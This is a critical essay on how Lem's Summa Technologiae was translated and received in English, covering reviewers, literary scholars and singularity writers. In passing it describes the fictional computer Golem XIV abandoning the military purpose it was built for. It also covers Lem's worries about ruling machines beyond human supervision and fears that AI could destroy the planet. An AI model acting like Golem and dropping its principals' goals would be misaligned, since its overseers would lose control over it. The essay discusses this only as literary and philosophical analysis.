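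The French philosopher Henri Bergson gave a warmer account of evolution in *Creative Evolution* (1907), arguing that a vital impulse keeps life inventing new forms and that the intellect cannot grasp this movement without intuition. Humanities scholars were reading him again when the translation appeared. In *Evolution is not all that*, a post on the publisher's blog, Zylinska presents Lem as a sober alternative to Bergson. Lem too sees evolution as open-ended, but he needs no vital impulse to explain it, and she writes that for him evolution "just happened."

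Zylinska also compares Lem with Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. Stiegler argued that an animal became human by standing up and beginning to handle things, so there were never complete human beings who only later picked up tools. If he is right, nobody can condemn technology by appealing to a purer nature that came before it. Zylinska thinks Lem also rules out the illusion of such a nature.

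Zylinska's comparison of Lem with Stiegler works only in part. She says that Stiegler goes beyond the old idea of technology as a tool, but Lem, in a definition she quotes, first calls technologies "means of bringing about certain collectively determined goals", though he adds that they also bring about goals nobody had in mind. Zylinska calls the resemblance unwitting, and Stiegler's book appeared thirty years after the Summa. Her reading also treats Lem as a precursor, but of media theory instead of virtual reality.

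Zylinska describes Lem as a "willing yet already critical adopter" of cybernetics. She recommends the *Summa* as a companion to Hayles's history of the field, *How We Became Posthuman*, because Lem wrote about the same Cold War from the other side. She gives few details of his criticism, though in chapter 4 of the *Summa* Lem objects to Ashby's plan for an intelligence amplifier and rejects any society run by a machine.

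She admires Lem less when he writes about people. He says he does not believe assurances built on "so-called humanism", but she finds that he quietly brings "some shards of humanism" back into the argument. Behind the misanthropy she sees sorrow about the human condition and a wish for it to be better, which he can satisfy only in metaphysics or fiction. Lem faulted Buddhism for its political passivity, and she thinks the same criticism applies to some extent to his own speculations.

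Zylinska quotes a passage from the first chapter as a sign of Lem's pessimism. Lem writes that man knows more about his dangerous tendencies than he did a hundred years ago and will know still more in another hundred, and adds, "Then he will make use of it." Zylinska finds this ominous, but it could just as well be hopeful. Lem has just said that only technology can deal with technology, and people would need to know their dangerous tendencies to restrain them. If he meant the line hopefully, the book is more humanist than Zylinska allows.

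Very little of the introduction concerns superintelligence. Zylinska praises Lem's predictions, including those of artificial intelligence, search engines, virtual reality and nanotechnology. She comes closest to discussing superintelligence when she reports an objection by the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who sees a logical weakness in Lem's belief that reason will develop without limit, overtake human intelligence and perhaps move in dangerous directions. She does not describe the intelligence amplifier, the machine that runs an economy or the scientific theories that no person could read. She thinks the book's lasting importance lies in its philosophy and grants that some of the science is out of date.

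### What the translation changes

Zylinska's translation of the Polish noun *rozum* affects how the book sounds to people interested in artificial intelligence. The word, which she calls to some extent foundational to the argument, can mean either "reason" or "intelligence". She chose "intelligence" because astrophysicists and AI researchers commonly use it. Her choice does not affect "intelligence amplifier", the book's closest term to superintelligence, because the Polish table of contents already uses *inteligencja* in that heading. But the Polish phrase behind "intelligent beings" describes beings endowed with reason, which suggests philosophy more than engineering.

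The choice may also have affected the book's last paragraph, where Lem praises the language of heredity. In Zylinska's version, the "lack of intelligence" of this language is more productive than human wisdom. Konior, who translated passages of the Summa herself, writes "lack of understanding".

Konior's phrase suits the argument better. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and by that standard evolution might count as intelligent. But it has no grasp of what it is doing, and Lem has just said, in Konior's translation, that it creates everything and "understands nothing".

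The two translators also differ, though not in a way that matters much, over the verb in the final sentence, in which nature's language makes philosophers and human language makes only philosophies. The Polish verb, as printed on the website Deliberatio, is *stwarza*, "creates". Lem uses a noun from the same verb in the title of chapter 7, "The Creation of Worlds". Konior keeps "creates", which echoes Genesis. Zylinska prefers "constructs", which fits Lem's habit of calling evolution a *Konstruktor*. She translates that noun as "Designer" and asks readers to remember its engineering sense.

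A more important sentence comes in the first chapter, just after Lem imagines that people might one day control processes inside the Sun. In Zylinska's translation, Lem writes that "man has not enlarged himself in any way", and that only his ability to do good and evil to others has increased significantly. Konior's version is "humans have not yet grown". She explains that the Polish verb, *wyogromniał*, means growing in stature, in the sense of becoming noble and worthy of one's purpose, and she starts her own theory of technology from this phrase.

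The verb comes from *ogromny*, "huge", so Zylinska stays close to the root, though in English it sounds like a remark about body size. Konior reads more into the word than it means by itself, but the context supports her reading. Lem says he mentions the Sun to draw a contrast, which is between an enormous power and the unchanged creature who would hold it.

Zylinska deliberately kept masculine forms such as "man" in her translation, taking Lem's view into account. He was "terribly irritated" by the American practice of writing "he or she" and refused to let publishers use it in his texts. The Polish *człowiek* is grammatically masculine but means a human being of either sex, so the English text sounds more old-fashioned than the original. Konior writes "humans", and in another passage refers to an inventor as "her".

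Zylinska's translation seems to lose some of Lem's imagery. In Konior's translation of the opening, Lem asks whether it is proper to discuss "future roses" while lost in "the flammable forests of the present". In Zylinska's, he asks whether talking about future events is a suitable occupation for people lost in "the transience of the here and now". Unless Lem rewrote the line between editions, Zylinska has replaced the image with an abstract statement, which is easier to read but loses the sense of danger. The flammable forests were probably important to Lem's meaning, because shortly afterwards he says that the destruction of all life on Earth has become entirely possible.

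The heading "A Megabyte Bomb" is a mistranslation. The Polish, *Bomba megabitowa*, refers to bits, and a byte is normally eight bits. Lem used the same title for a 1999 essay collection, for which Author Wars' *Bomba megabitowa*, a bibliographic entry, correctly suggests "The Megabit Bomb". The mistake is easy to make. Even *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej I*, a Polish article on new kinds of catastrophe in fiction, has "After the megabyte bomb" as its English title.

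The factor of eight between bits and bytes is unimportant, because the phrase seems to be a play on megaton bombs and not a measurement. The choice of unit matters a little more, because information theorists measure channel capacity in bits, and Lem is treating science as a channel here. Bytes usually measure computer storage, so "megabyte" makes him sound worried about running out of memory.

"Information Farming" is a better translation, although the original term was harder to translate. The Polish *hodowla* covers both breeding animals and culturing bacteria, and Lem's proposal involves both growth and selection over generations. "Breeding" would have emphasized the selection, but "farming" gives a fair idea of the whole proposal.

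### What the first reviewers made of it

Simon Ings, a British novelist and science writer, reviewed the translation in *New Scientist* on 20 May 2013, according to Lem.pl's *Forgotten Masterwork*. He was amazed at how much Lem had got right, and listed artificial intelligence, the theory of search engines, bionics, virtual reality, the technological singularity and nanotechnology.

Wikipedia's editors cite Ings's review for the claim that Lem discussed the singularity. The sentence they rely on, reproduced in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, is weak support because it lists the singularity as one of six items, and Ings attaches no argument or passage to it. His wording also closely follows Zylinska's introduction. She too writes of how much Lem got right "or even managed to predict", and both give "ariadnology" and "phantomatics" as Lem's names for search theory and virtual reality. Her list includes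 the limitations of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence but not the singularity. Ings seems to have adapted her list and added the singularity himself.

The word "singularity" had appeared a week earlier in *Devourer of Encyclopedias* (2013), a review by David Auerbach, an American writer and former software engineer, which the Los Angeles Review of Books published on 13 May. He too begins with a list of Lem's subjects, and the last entry is "singularity" and "transhumanism", both in quotation marks. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.) He uses neither word again. Neither review is therefore good evidence that Lem had a theory of the singularity, though both show that in 2013 a reviewer could expect readers to recognise the term.

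Auerbach's own summary of the book is much closer to chapter 4. He writes that society is growing exponentially more complex and that people's capacity to regulate it is not keeping up. In his view, they will need technologies they cannot fully control, because any technology they could fully control would be too weak to help. Auerbach thus extends Lem's dilemma about the planetary coordinator from one machine to technology in general.

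In places Auerbach goes further than Lem. He says Lem announces that humanity is on the brink of becoming obsolete, which the Summa presents as only one of several possible outcomes. He also describes "The Creation of Worlds" as a chapter about evolution and the possibility of creating intelligence through genetic algorithms, which are programs that improve a set of candidate solutions by mutation and selection. This is misleading as a description of information farming, because it presents Lem's alternative to an intelligent machine as a way to build one.

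Auerbach did not think that machine intelligence was close. In 1981 Lem had spoken of self-programming computers a million times faster than ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s. Auerbach says Lem got the date right, 2000, but describes his own laptop as "little smarter" than ENIAC despite being a million times faster. He thought the problems Lem raised were not yet urgent, because real artificial intelligence had proved extremely difficult, if not impossible.

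That judgement was out of date within ten years, when programs that learned from examples could converse on almost any subject and their designers could not fully explain how the programs produced their answers. Auerbach had come close to seeing why. He contrasted the rule-based model of the mind associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, which was easier to program, with the cybernetic model, which relied on feedback and was "algorithmically opaque". He thought the cybernetic model was closer to life.

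Finn Brunton, a historian of digital technology, was more interested in what people ask machines to do. In his review *Summa Technologiae by Stanislaw Lem*, published in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, Brunton (2014) quotes Wiener on automated nuclear defence. Wiener warned that people who program a machine to win a war must think carefully about what they mean by winning, because the machine will not share the prejudices and compromises that people use to judge victory. Brunton says Lem keeps returning to such questions, including how to evaluate the conclusions of systems too complex for anyone to understand.

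This is a good account of what worries Lem in "The Dangers of Electrocracy". Brunton's modern parallel is the power to predict people's behaviour by analysing large amounts of data. Lem's worry does not require a machine more intelligent than people, and Brunton does not introduce one.

Andrew Pickering, a historian of British cybernetics, also reviewed the translation. According to boundary 2, he took up the idea that natural adaptive systems are like brains and that people could use them. This idea is closer to information farming, and to Lem's aquarium of magnetised ciliates, than to anything in Ings's list.

 

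*The Art of Conjecturing*, a review in The New Inquiry, argues that a prophecy loses much of its interest when it comes true, because the events that confirm it also make it obsolete. The reviewer values Lem's inventiveness more than his accuracy, and thinks this inventiveness came from writing fiction, although Lem insisted that he was following the scientist's method. For the reviewer, the book's important idea is that people might stop copying nature and learn to create as freely as a fantasy writer does.

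The same reviewer pays more attention to politics than the others do. Lem survived the German occupation with forged papers, and in the late 1940s the authorities penalised a scientific newsletter he wrote for because he had criticised the official Soviet theory of heredity. The reviewer connects this history with a passage in which Lem says that rulers who suppress a society's oscillations by force replace self-organization with violence, and that tyranny and fascism arose this way. Lem makes much the same objection to a ruling machine, though the reviewer does not make the connection.

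Leś describes the English reception as warm but nostalgic. He calls the popular enthusiasm retrofuturist, meaning that readers enjoyed being reminded of what someone had once anticipated. His description fits Ings's list well but fits Brunton and Auerbach less well, because they treat Lem's questions as unanswered.

Some readers admired the book but not the theorists with whom it was associated. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recommended it on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth, in *Books to Read While the Algae Grow in Your Fur, June 2013* (2013). He thought the cybernetics made it a bit of a period piece and some of Lem's ideas about implementation were obsolete, but the general notions were still very relevant. He thanked Zylinska for a labour of love and asked readers to ignore her attempt to promote Lem as the next big thing in Continental theory, the tradition of Bergson and Stiegler. Auerbach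 ended his review by attacking critical theorists who rarely learn the science they criticise, and offered Lem as a more rigorous model.

Shalizi's complaint is a little unfair. Zylinska reports that Lem called the French philosopher Jacques Derrida a lunatic and Hegel an idiot, and says he would probably not have been a great fan of Gilles Deleuze, who had revived interest in Bergson. She knew she was placing him among people he disliked. But Shalizi is right that readers can follow the book without these philosophers, as the early reviewers mostly did.

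The reviewers' main criticisms concern the book's form. Auerbach finds it denser than nearly all of Lem's fiction and calls it a "fantasia" with no unified theory. He also says Lem pushes his analogy between evolution and computing without examining where the two might differ. Shalizi likewise sees a series of explorations without a central thesis, though he does not seem to mind.

Brunton is the most critical. He praises Zylinska's "lucid, brisk translation" and says it helps untangle Lem's sentences, but he finds the reasons for the book's neglect "clear once we begin reading". Lem spends many pages describing the state of cybernetics, astronomy and computing to prepare for his thought experiments, and some sections are repetitive. Brunton contrasts this with Lem's reviews of books that do not exist, where Lem could go straight to the ideas without explaining how anything works.

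This is a fair warning to new readers, but it explains less about the neglect than Brunton suggests. He says the book remained "untranslated for decades", which is true only of English.

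## Science fiction scholars: the four essays of 2013

In November 2013, six months after the first reviews, the American journal Science Fiction Studies printed four essays, edited by Rob Latham, on the translation. The contributors were literary scholars who knew Lem's novels and stories well, and all four compared the Summa with his fiction. They were more interested in what kind of book Lem had written than in how much he got right, a question the first reviewers had often asked.

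### The Cyberiad as a mirror

N. Katherine Hayles, who co-edited the series in which the translation appeared, argues in her summary in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (2013) that the *Summa* is worth reading now because it contains ideas nobody has yet taken up seriously and because it sheds light on Lem's fiction, especially *The Cyberiad*. Her first reason is almost the opposite of a precursor reading, because it values the book for what has not happened. Information farming would be an obvious example.

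*The Cyberiad*, which Lem published in 1965, a year after the *Summa*, is a collection of comic fables about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot inventors who build machines for kings and tyrants. Hayles calls the two books mirror images. The prose of the *Summa* is serious to the point of awkwardness, while the fables are full of puns, alliteration and invented words. She suspects that Lem was straining to win credit with scientists in the *Summa* and wrote more freely afterwards. In a line that Leś quotes, she says it is as if his restraint had "acted like a pressure valve on his imagination".

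She finds the same reversal in the ideas. Lem scorns some notions in the *Summa* as ungrounded science fiction, then builds stories on them in *The Cyberiad*, where he can explore their ethical and cultural meaning through satire.

One of the fables comes close to this pattern because it recalls Ashby's calculation about air molecules that spell out the binomial theorem. A pirate who robs travellers of information instead of gold captures Trurl and Klapaucius. They build him a demon that watches the molecules in a barrel of stale air and writes down every true statement they happen to spell. The pirate is soon helpless under miles of paper tape covered in accurate statements that are useless to him. The story also shows that a machine can select for truth and still overwhelm its owner, a point missing from the calculation. However, Lem objected in the Summa that Ashby's method was inadequate,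 which is different from dismissing it as science fiction.

Other fables fit the mirror less well. In one, Trurl gives a deposed tyrant a miniature kingdom in a box, with artificial subjects to oppress, and Klapaucius is horrified because subjects who imitate suffering perfectly must really suffer. Lem proposes inhabited artificial worlds in chapter 7 of the Summa, and in chapter 4 he already worries that scrapping a machine might mean destroying a person. The fable develops an idea that he also took seriously in the treatise.

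The contrast in style is also less sharp than Hayles suggests. She cites the translator, Joanna Zylinska, for her view that the prose is stilted, but Zylinska's introduction praises the book's wit and "linguistic playfulness". Lem sounds like Trurl on the second page of his first chapter, where he remarks that malcontents have found fault with God's work ever since the *Homo sapiens* model went into production, and leaves the matter to "theotechnologists".

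Lem gave a different account of why he wrote both kinds of book. He told Csicsery-Ronay in 1986 that he chose whichever form made him write, and compared himself to rising dough because his interests grew in every direction at once. He said he put certain problems, above all the growth of science beyond human understanding, into his discursive books because he saw no way to put them into fiction. This is hard to believe, since he had by then published two novels about exactly this problem, and Hayles's comparison is more reliable on this point than his memory.

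### A book of several voices

In *Indecision and Splendid Excess*, Wittenberg (2013), a scholar of English and cinema at the University of Iowa, looks more closely at how Lem argues. He starts from the analogy between biological and technological evolution, on which much of the *Summa* depends. Lem never quite settles how far the analogy goes. Sometimes technology merely resembles life, and sometimes the two seem to be a single process. Wittenberg thinks this indecision is a strength of the book and possibly its philosophical essence.

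Leś quotes the most exact version of the claim, in which Wittenberg says that Lem refuses to decide how to move "from morphological resemblance to ontological equivalence". Two things resemble each other morphologically if they have a similar form, as a submarine and a whale do. They are ontologically equivalent if they are fundamentally the same kind of thing. Anyone arguing from analogy needs to say which they mean, because what is true of whales need not be true of submarines.

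Wittenberg has ample material in the text. In the first chapter, Lem says that people use technologies as organs. In chapter 4, he warns that a society has more freedom to change than all the organisms in evolution taken together, because a society, unlike a species, can replace its whole system at once. The warning limits how far biology can explain politics, but Lem keeps borrowing from biology for the rest of the book.

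Wittenberg also hears several speakers in the Summa who disagree with one another. Some talk like cyberneticists, while others tell anecdotes or make fun of the cyberneticists. He compares them to the squabbling duplicates of Ijon Tichy, the space traveller in Lem's *Star Diaries*. He thinks the satirical voices usefully undermine Lem's more solemn use of biology. He adds that Lem's theory of language in the Summa may be too limited for a full analysis of technological evolution, but that this may also have left Lem free to speculate.

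This explains a good deal about how the book reads, including why Lem can condemn ruling machines in one section of chapter 4 and treat them as nearly unavoidable at the end of it. But a writer can state objections to his own view without having several minds, as philosophers have done since Plato. In the chapter on phantomatics, one imagined speaker argues that people who commit murder in an artificial world harm nobody and may lose the urge to kill. Another replies that they are practising for real murder. Lem largely sides with the second speaker and says there are good reasons not to allow complete freedom in artificial worlds.

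Counting every inconsistency as a merit is also too generous. Wittenberg says that people read such works more to admire them than to use them. For such readers it hardly matters whether an argument succeeds, but it mattered to Lem. The Polish critic Henryk Markiewicz found Lem's next treatise, *The Philosophy of Chance*, possessed by four demons: analogy, infinite regress, free association and a profusion of terms. Leś sees the same demons in the Summa. Markiewicz thought them faults, and Lem came to agree, admitting that he had given in to one analogy after another and so contradicted other passages of his own book.

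### Golem XIV and the message from the stars

Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who interviewed Lem in 1986, calls the *Summa* the most significant missing piece of Lem's work in English. In *Science Fiction Studies*, he traces its themes through two later novels, *His Master's Voice* (1968) and *Golem XIV* (1981). He thinks Lem varied the same themes by giving them to different narrators. According to Leś, he sees no sharp border between the essays in the *Summa* and the fictional essays in these novels.

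*His Master's Voice* is the memoir of Peter Hogarth, a mathematician who joins a secret American project to decipher a stream of neutrinos that seems to be a message from another civilization. The scientists extract a few fragments but never learn what the message means, or even whether it is one. For Csicsery-Ronay, the novel is about the limits of human understanding, and Hogarth sees in the message a hope that technological civilizations can become benevolent. The *Summa* describes similar limits, since people there face a machine's theories much as Hogarth faces the neutrinos. Hogarth's hope is harder to find in the *Summa*, where Lem mostly discusses whether civilizations can last and says less about whether they become kind.

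In *Golem XIV*, the American military builds a series of increasingly powerful computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth machine in the Golem line has no interest in American supremacy, which it finds trivial compared with questions about existence. The military gives up on it, and it goes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scholars who can follow only part of its thinking. The whole work is available in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem's volume of introductions to imaginary books. Lem surrounds two of the machine's lectures with a foreword, an introduction, a set of instructions and an afterword, as if they were historical documents.

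The first lecture is about human beings and reads like a continuation of "A Lampoon of Evolution". Golem says that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, and that evolution's later products are poorer than its first ones. An alga, for example, lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle has to hunt. To become more intelligent, it says, people will have to give up the nature that evolution gave them. The second lecture is about Golem itself. It describes a ladder of minds, which an intelligence can climb only by rebuilding itself, without knowing whether it will survive. Afterwards Golem falls silent, and people argue about whether it has climbed, broken down or died.

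Csicsery-Ronay describes Golem as a computer "on the threshold of becoming a singularity". He uses the word loosely, since a singularity is usually a moment in history, not a machine. A Polish article, *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* ("Reason Set Free: Golem XIV as an Example of Technological Singularity"), also applies the term to Golem. It gives several meanings of the term, including a horizon beyond which nobody can predict and the emergence of conscious artificial intelligence, and presents the novel as a picture of how an ordinary computer might develop into a conscious superintelligence.

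That is a fair description of *Golem XIV* but would be a poor one of the Summa. Golem is a single mind with opinions, and it abandons the purpose people built it for, whereas the economic regulators in the Summa keep to their designers' goals. Golem also knows how a mind might raise itself to a higher level, and no machine in chapter 4 or "Information Farming" knows this.

Csicsery-Ronay goes too far when he calls Golem the voice of the Summa's "triumphant techno-evolution". In the Summa, Lem allows that a civilization may lose its game with nature, and he advises against building an electronic superman. *Golem XIV* is better read as evidence of what Lem came to think in the following decade, and even that is uncertain, because a character is speaking. When Csicsery-Ronay asked whether Lem's fictional geniuses were self-portraits, Lem answered that hard problems needed the best minds, as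 a kidney patient needs a urologist and not a cobbler. He granted that their mental life came from him, since he had nowhere else to get it, but he called geniuses such as Hogarth half-illusions and said that books can be cleverer than their authors.

### The missing politics

Paweł Frelik, a Polish scholar of science fiction, is the harshest of the four. He grants in Science Fiction Studies that the Summa is the most complete and systematic statement of Lem's vision of science and technology, and useful for interpreting the fiction. But he finds it "severely compromised" as a text in its own right by a complete lack of attention to the social, economic and political conditions in which people develop technology. He thinks this is unusual for Lem, who deals with politics more or less openly in most of his other work, and suggests that Lem preferred to express his political sympathies in fiction.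 Frelik also collects examples of the book's optimism.

*His Master's Voice* supports the contrast between the *Summa* and Lem's fiction. In the novel, the military supervises Hogarth's project, and when he and a colleague suspect that the message could yield a terrible weapon, they have to decide whom to tell. The *Summa* rarely mentions who would employ the people who might build an information farm.

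Censorship explains part of this. A Polish author in 1964 could not publish a book without the state's approval, and a long treatise on how societies regulate themselves was bound to attract attention. Lem's *Dialogues*, which appeared in 1957 at the height of the thaw, had used cybernetics to analyse the weaknesses of the communist system, according to Lem.pl's *71 books*. Leś, who accepts that both censorship and self-censorship played a part, adds that Lem was disappointed by readers' response to *Dialogues*, and finds it unsurprising that he moved his political worries into stories.

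Lem is cautious in places. In "The Dangers of Electrocracy" and "Cybernetics and Sociology", he generally takes his examples of political conflict from capitalism. He lists tyranny, absolutism and fascism as systems that keep order by force, then writes "and so on", and Polish readers could complete the list themselves. Censorship excuses Lem, but knowing why he could not explain how politics shapes technology does not help readers who want to understand the subject.

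The better reply to Frelik is that "complete lack" is an exaggeration. Lem's warnings about machine rule are political on any reading, and their details are often economic. He points out that a regulator's instructions might be contradictory, because it cannot both automate production and reduce unemployment unless somebody pays to retrain the workers. He imagines how the owners of Stafford Beer's self-running steel mill would react if its "brain" decided to nationalise the mill or halve its profits. He also asks whose interests a board supervising a ruling machine would represent. He says that in the United States of the early 1960s, such a board would have blocked free health care and a pension system, much as President Kennedy's opponents had done.

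Leś also thinks Lem is perceptive about society when he discusses phantomatics. Lem expects a murderer to plead in court that he believed he was inside an artificial vision. A built-in censor that stopped the vision whenever the user turned violent would rule out most of literature, because a user playing Hamlet has to stab Polonius. A device that connected everybody for life would end the civilization in one generation, which Lem calls a pleasant form of suicide.

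These replies count against Frelik's wording more than his argument. Nearly all of Lem's examples concern what technology does to society. Frelik's complaint is about how money, power and institutions determine which technologies people build, and Lem says much less about that. He mentions illegal phantomats, for instance, but immediately sets them aside as "more a policing problem than a cybernetic one". He does not ask who would own the legal ones or what the owners would want from their customers. He also treats the growth of science largely as if it followed a natural curve, though governments were paying for much of it and could have stopped.

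Leś concedes much of this. He thinks the American novelist Daniel F. Galouye saw further in *Simulacron-3*, published the same year as the Summa. In that novel a company builds a simulated city to replace opinion polls, and people fight over who will control it. Because he was telling a story, Galouye had to give his machine an owner and a use, which an essayist can leave out.

Majewski finds an implicit politics in Lem's thought, a kind of utopian liberalism that depends on the hidden assumption that people are rational. If he is right, the book's plan for humanity to redesign itself contains a view of who should make such decisions and how well they would make them. Frelik's title, "Impossible Utopia", suggests that he and Majewski hold similar views.

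### Leś on the reception

In 2015 Mariusz Leś compared the four essays with the book's popular reputation. He says commentators have always tried to pull Lem toward either literature or philosophy. Popular readers like to claim that the Summa is more relevant now than when Lem wrote it. Leś calls this enthusiasm "retrofuturist", using a definition by the scholars Elizabeth Guffey and Kate Lemay. A retrofuturist reader enjoys an old picture of the future for its own sake. The question of whether it was accurate adds to the charm, but the reader does not expect to learn from it what will happen next.

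This is a useful name for one way of enjoying the book, though Leś gives little evidence that English-speaking readers enjoyed it this way. He cites the Polish Wikipedia, a Polish encyclopedia of fantasy and an afterword by the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski for the popular claim that the Summa has become more relevant. His one English-language example, Peter Butko's 2006 essay, is a scientist's attempt to take the argument seriously.

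According to Leś, the scholars in *Science Fiction Studies* avoid retrofuturism, but in doing so they question the independence of the *Summa* and subordinate it to Lem's fiction. His criticism applies most to Hayles, who values the translation for the new readings of *The Cyberiad* it makes possible, and to Csicsery-Ronay, who is most interested in what later became of the book's themes. Wittenberg does analyse the argument of the *Summa*, although he borrows his best comparison from *The Star Diaries*. The criticism applies least to Frelik, who judges the book on its own and finds it lacking.

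Leś also says that Lem remains at the margin of the philosophy of science. Lem had hoped that specialists would argue with the book and develop its ideas, but they mostly corrected his terms and methods. Literary scholars have done most of the research on his non-fiction since then. Leś admits that the Summa has had many descendants but calls them mainly inbred, and Lem's own sequels and commentaries support this. The notices by Pickering and Shalizi are among the exceptions in English, but neither started a debate about the information barrier or the farming of theories.

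### Reading the Summa through the fiction

It is natural to read Lem's fiction and the Summa together, and many readers use the Summa to explain the fiction rather than the reverse. SF Encyclopedia treats it as the key to his fiction, and Konior writes in Big Think that it contains the rationale for everything Lem wrote. These readers still have to decide whether the treatise is right, which is easier to forget when the novels are used to explain it.

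Lem would have objected to the second approach. He told Csicsery-Ronay that there was "nothing fantastic" about his discursive books and that in them he was "merely expressing my convictions". Leś agrees that everything Lem said about the Summa suggests he wanted his claims tested. But Leś asks why critics should consider only the confidence Lem showed in interviews, when so much of Lem's work casts doubt on whether anyone can be so confident.

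That is a reasonable way to read Lem, but it leaves open how to judge his arguments. His claim that science will run short of people is based on growth rates, so anyone can check the arithmetic or compare the prediction with what happened. His claim that nobody could supervise a machine running an economy depends on what such machines are like. Neither claim becomes more or less likely because a talking computer in Lem's later fiction expresses a similar thought. Majewski's study, first published in Polish in 2007, shows that a critic can largely do without the fiction. He mentions the fiction often but only in passing, because analyzing it in detail would complicate his argument.

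The fiction is helpful where Lem left something out of the *Summa*. Readers who know the kingdom in a box are likely to ask what we owe the inhabitants of an artificial world, and readers of *His Master's Voice* will notice how few of the scientists in the *Summa* work under military command. The fiction is misleading when readers interpret the treatise through one of its characters. Many English-speaking readers met Golem decades before they could read chapter 4 in full, and those who remember Golem's lectures may expect the chapter to describe a superior mind with plans of its own. Lem's examples there are mostly duller machines, such as the regulator that promotes a medicine against tooth decay.

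## Singularity writers: Giulio Prisco and Lee Billings

Csicsery-Ronay applied the word "singularity" to a computer in Lem's fiction. In 2014 three essayists writing for a wider public discussed the Summa itself alongside the singularity: Giulio Prisco on the science and science fiction website io9, Lee Billings in the magazine Nautilus, and Rick Searle on a blog.

In this sense, a singularity is a predicted point after which people can no longer foresee or control what happens, usually because minds greater than theirs have taken over invention. In the best-known version, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that it would then create still greater intelligence ever faster.

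Vinge names four ways the singularity might come about. A computer or a large network of computers might become superhumanly intelligent, people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He regards superhuman intelligence as the essence of the idea, so rapid change alone is not enough. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thinks he meant ordinary progress. A prediction in an older book that the future will be strange, with nothing more specific, is therefore only weak evidence that its author had thought of a singularity.

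### Prisco's evidence

Prisco, an Italian writer active in the transhumanist movement, recommends the Summa warmly and is a good guide to parts of it. He uses the mobile phone to illustrate Lem's comparison of technology with living things, since phones change in response to their users and change them in turn. He also cites one of Lem's best arguments about machine minds. Flight seemed unique to living things when only birds and insects could fly, but now lifeless devices fly too, and Lem thinks the same reasoning applies to intelligence.

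The singularity takes up much less of the article. Prisco says that Lem formulates his own "sober, grim concept of technological singularity", and offers three quotations. In the first, Lem announces "a new chapter in the Book of Technology" that will give man a completely new type of control over himself. In the second, he says that a machine's personality will be very unlike a human's and that people can expect dangers they cannot imagine today. Prisco compares this with Vinge's idea of a point in history after which things become impossible to imagine. The third describes a self-repairing system the size of ten Moons whose inner processes can produce intelligent, feeling creatures.

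The first two quotations come from "Scientific Myths", the short section of chapter 4 in which Lem dismisses the idea of building an artificial person. Prisco ends the first at "over himself", but Lem's sentence continues "that is, over his organism", and the next sentence is about immortality and reversing ageing. Lem predicts that people will gain control over their own bodies, whereas in a singularity they lose control.

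Prisco's adjectives fit the passage better than his noun does. Lem goes on to say that such goals may prove as illusory as the alchemists' gold, and that what people lose in reaching one may make it absurd. For example, people who hibernate for a million years will wake to find that the culture that shaped them is gone.

In the second quotation, Prisco uses an ellipsis to skip several paragraphs. In them, Lem guesses that cybernetics may need a hundred or even a thousand years to catch up with evolution, denies that thinking machines will revolt, and says nobody knows whether machines will develop personalities at all. Without that last caveat, his remark about what such a personality would be like reads as a forecast. Prisco also cuts off the sentence about unimaginable dangers before Lem rules out "a return of demons and monsters".

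Lem also does not treat the unimaginable as a barrier. He says immediately afterwards that people cannot imagine most of these future problems, but that he will outline a few anyway. He then describes the intelligence amplifier and the machine that runs an economy. He is just as wary about forecasting ordinary inventions. In the first chapter, he recalls that the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a founder of the mathematical study of strategy, wrote a book in 1948 that forecast the development of atomic weapons about as badly as anyone could. Unforeseen consequences are common in history, so they are not enough to make a singularity.

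The third quotation is about building an artificial world inhabited by intelligent creatures. The designer who made them stands outside it and knows far more than they do. In Vinge's singularity, by contrast, the makers no longer understand what they have made.

### Closer parallels with Vinge

A passage at the end of chapter 2 would have served Prisco better. There Lem says man has to build a series of "intermediaries" between himself and nature, each a more powerful amplifier of the intellect than the last. He thinks readers can partly understand how people in that future will feel, because both are human. That understanding will end when man gives up his "imperfect and impermanent body" and becomes a higher being, alien to us. Lem says his forecast must stop before that point.

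The break Lem describes is a limit to foresight, and a being superior to present-day humans lies beyond it. But people build all the intermediaries, so there is no runaway process, and the higher being is a redesigned human. Lem also places the break "in a thousand or a million years' time". Vinge remarks that science fiction writers could once set such things millions of years in the future, but later saw the unknowable coming soon. By that description, Lem belongs with the earlier writers.

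Prisco concedes that Lem was not a transhumanist or a "singularity enthusiast" before the term existed. His reason is that Lem suspected future generations might lose interest in such projects, as people lost interest in turning other metals into gold once physicists could do it. This concedes more than a lack of enthusiasm, because the gold example shows people not bothering to do something they can do. It conflicts with Vinge's argument that a singularity will happen if it can, since each advance in automation brings such an advantage in business or war that a ban would only let somebody else get there first.

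Lem is much closer to Vinge at the end of chapter 4, where he dismisses the idea of outlawing machines whose results people cannot assess. Prisco does not mention that argument.

Prisco later republished his essay, with a few corrections, in *Strange consciousness*, an issue of the Turing Church newsletter that also announces a conference for early 2024. The new introduction is about superintelligent AI, a term the essay never uses. Prisco suggests that such minds might resemble the living ocean in *Solaris*, and reuses the line about machine personality to show how alien they could be. But he also says the novel leaves open whether the ocean is a superintelligent being or a life form with an unthinking metabolism, and it would depict superintelligence only in the first case.

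### Billings at the Singularity Summit

Billings first read parts of the Summa while reporting on people who expected a singularity. In September 2007 he spent two days in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, an annual gathering of scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs. He recalls in Nautilus talking to the investor Peter Thiel, who expected a good singularity to be the biggest boom ever if it did not blow up the world first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told Billings he feared that artificial minds might rapidly destroy the planet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who joined by teleconference, expected the singularity around the middle of the century and reportedly took some 150 vitamin supplements a day, hoping to live to see it.

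At his motel each night, Billings read the fragments of the book then available in English. To his surprise, most of them concerned the subjects he had been hearing about all day. When he asked, very few people at the summit knew the book or its author. He grants that this was understandable, since there was no full English translation.

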